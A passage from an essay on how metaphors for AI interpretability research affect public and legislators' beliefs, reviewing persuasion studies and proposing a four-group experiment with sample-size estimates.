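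Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the control group to engage, by clicking a link or registering for or attending the seminar. Expert information worked about as well. It made no difference whether an email emphasised economic competition or social and ethical harm.

Schiff and Schiff call the stories persuasive, but a click doesn't show that a legislator agreed with a story, only that she was interested. She might open a story about facial recognition because she already opposes it, or because she wants to know what her opponents will say. The 30% increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. The result suggests that advocates can get a legislator's attention with a good example as easily as with a fact sheet. But the stories were about events and rivalries, and nobody has run the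 same test with a metaphor like "MRI for AI" in the subject line.

### What a single session can't detect

Hou and colleagues limit their result to immediate effects. A small effect could still matter because news about AI reaches so many people. If a choice of words changed the minds of one reader in a hundred, that would be 100,000 people in an audience of ten million. To detect a shift from 50% to 51% on a yes-or-no question, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group.

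Effects might also build up over years of reading that models "think". A short experiment can't reproduce this, and it may not have a clean comparison group either. Among Hou and colleagues' participants, 89% had already used a chatbot, and many must have read articles that describe AI in human terms. Reading seven pages of plainer prose would be unlikely to undo that. But an experiment can also exaggerate the effect of a single article, because outside experiments people skim articles, forget most of what they read and aren't tested on it.

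The researchers had to keep the facts the same in both versions to isolate the effect of the words. This is also the study's most serious limitation, because writers who choose a metaphor may then choose different facts to go with it. A reporter who begins with "scientists can read Claude's thoughts" has little reason to add that some of the descriptions are false, and an editor may cut that caveat if it spoils the story. The metaphor would then mislead readers through what the article leaves out, which an experiment with matched texts can't detect.

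### An experiment nobody has reported here

None of these experiments tested a microscope, a brain scan or mind-reading as a description of interpretability. A good test would start from a single finding, such as the swap of Texas for California inside Claude. Four groups would read the same short article about it, with different words for the method:

- researchers looked inside the model with a microscope
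- researchers scanned the model's brain
- researchers read the model's thoughts
- researchers analysed the numbers that the model computes

The last text is the control. It should be as long and as easy to read as the others and present the researchers as equally competent. Otherwise, those differences, rather than the metaphors, could explain any effect on readers' beliefs. A fifth group would read about something unrelated because, as with crime, reading about the subject at all might change people's views.

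It would be better to ask about the beliefs these metaphors might distort than about trust in general, since people can trust AI for many reasons. The main question could be: "If someone asked this model 100 short questions, for how many could the researchers explain how it reached its answer?" Responses could be roughly compared with Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Further questions could ask whether two teams would arrive at the same explanation, whether the method would catch a model that was lying, and whether a company should be free to release a model once its researchers have looked inside and found nothing wrong.

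Half of each group that reads about the finding should also read a caveat giving the one-in-four estimate. The researchers could then compare the caveat's effect with the metaphor's. If "brain scan" raised the average answer from 40 to 45 and the caveat lowered it to 28, companies would do more good by adding the caveat than by dropping the metaphor. If people who read about a brain scan ignored the caveat, the metaphor would be a bigger problem.

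If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 520 people per group, or 2,100 for the four main groups. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between each metaphor and the control text, after correcting for three comparisons. Testing whether a metaphor weakens the caveat would take several times as many people. The researchers should also question the same people again a few weeks later and repeat the experiment with other findings, since Inie and colleagues' first result changed when they switched products.

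A follow-up study could test what happens when people retell the story. Each participant would write a headline and a three-sentence summary for a friend, and a new participant would read only that summary before answering the same questions. The researchers could count how often participants kept the caveat with each metaphor, then repeat the procedure with journalists.
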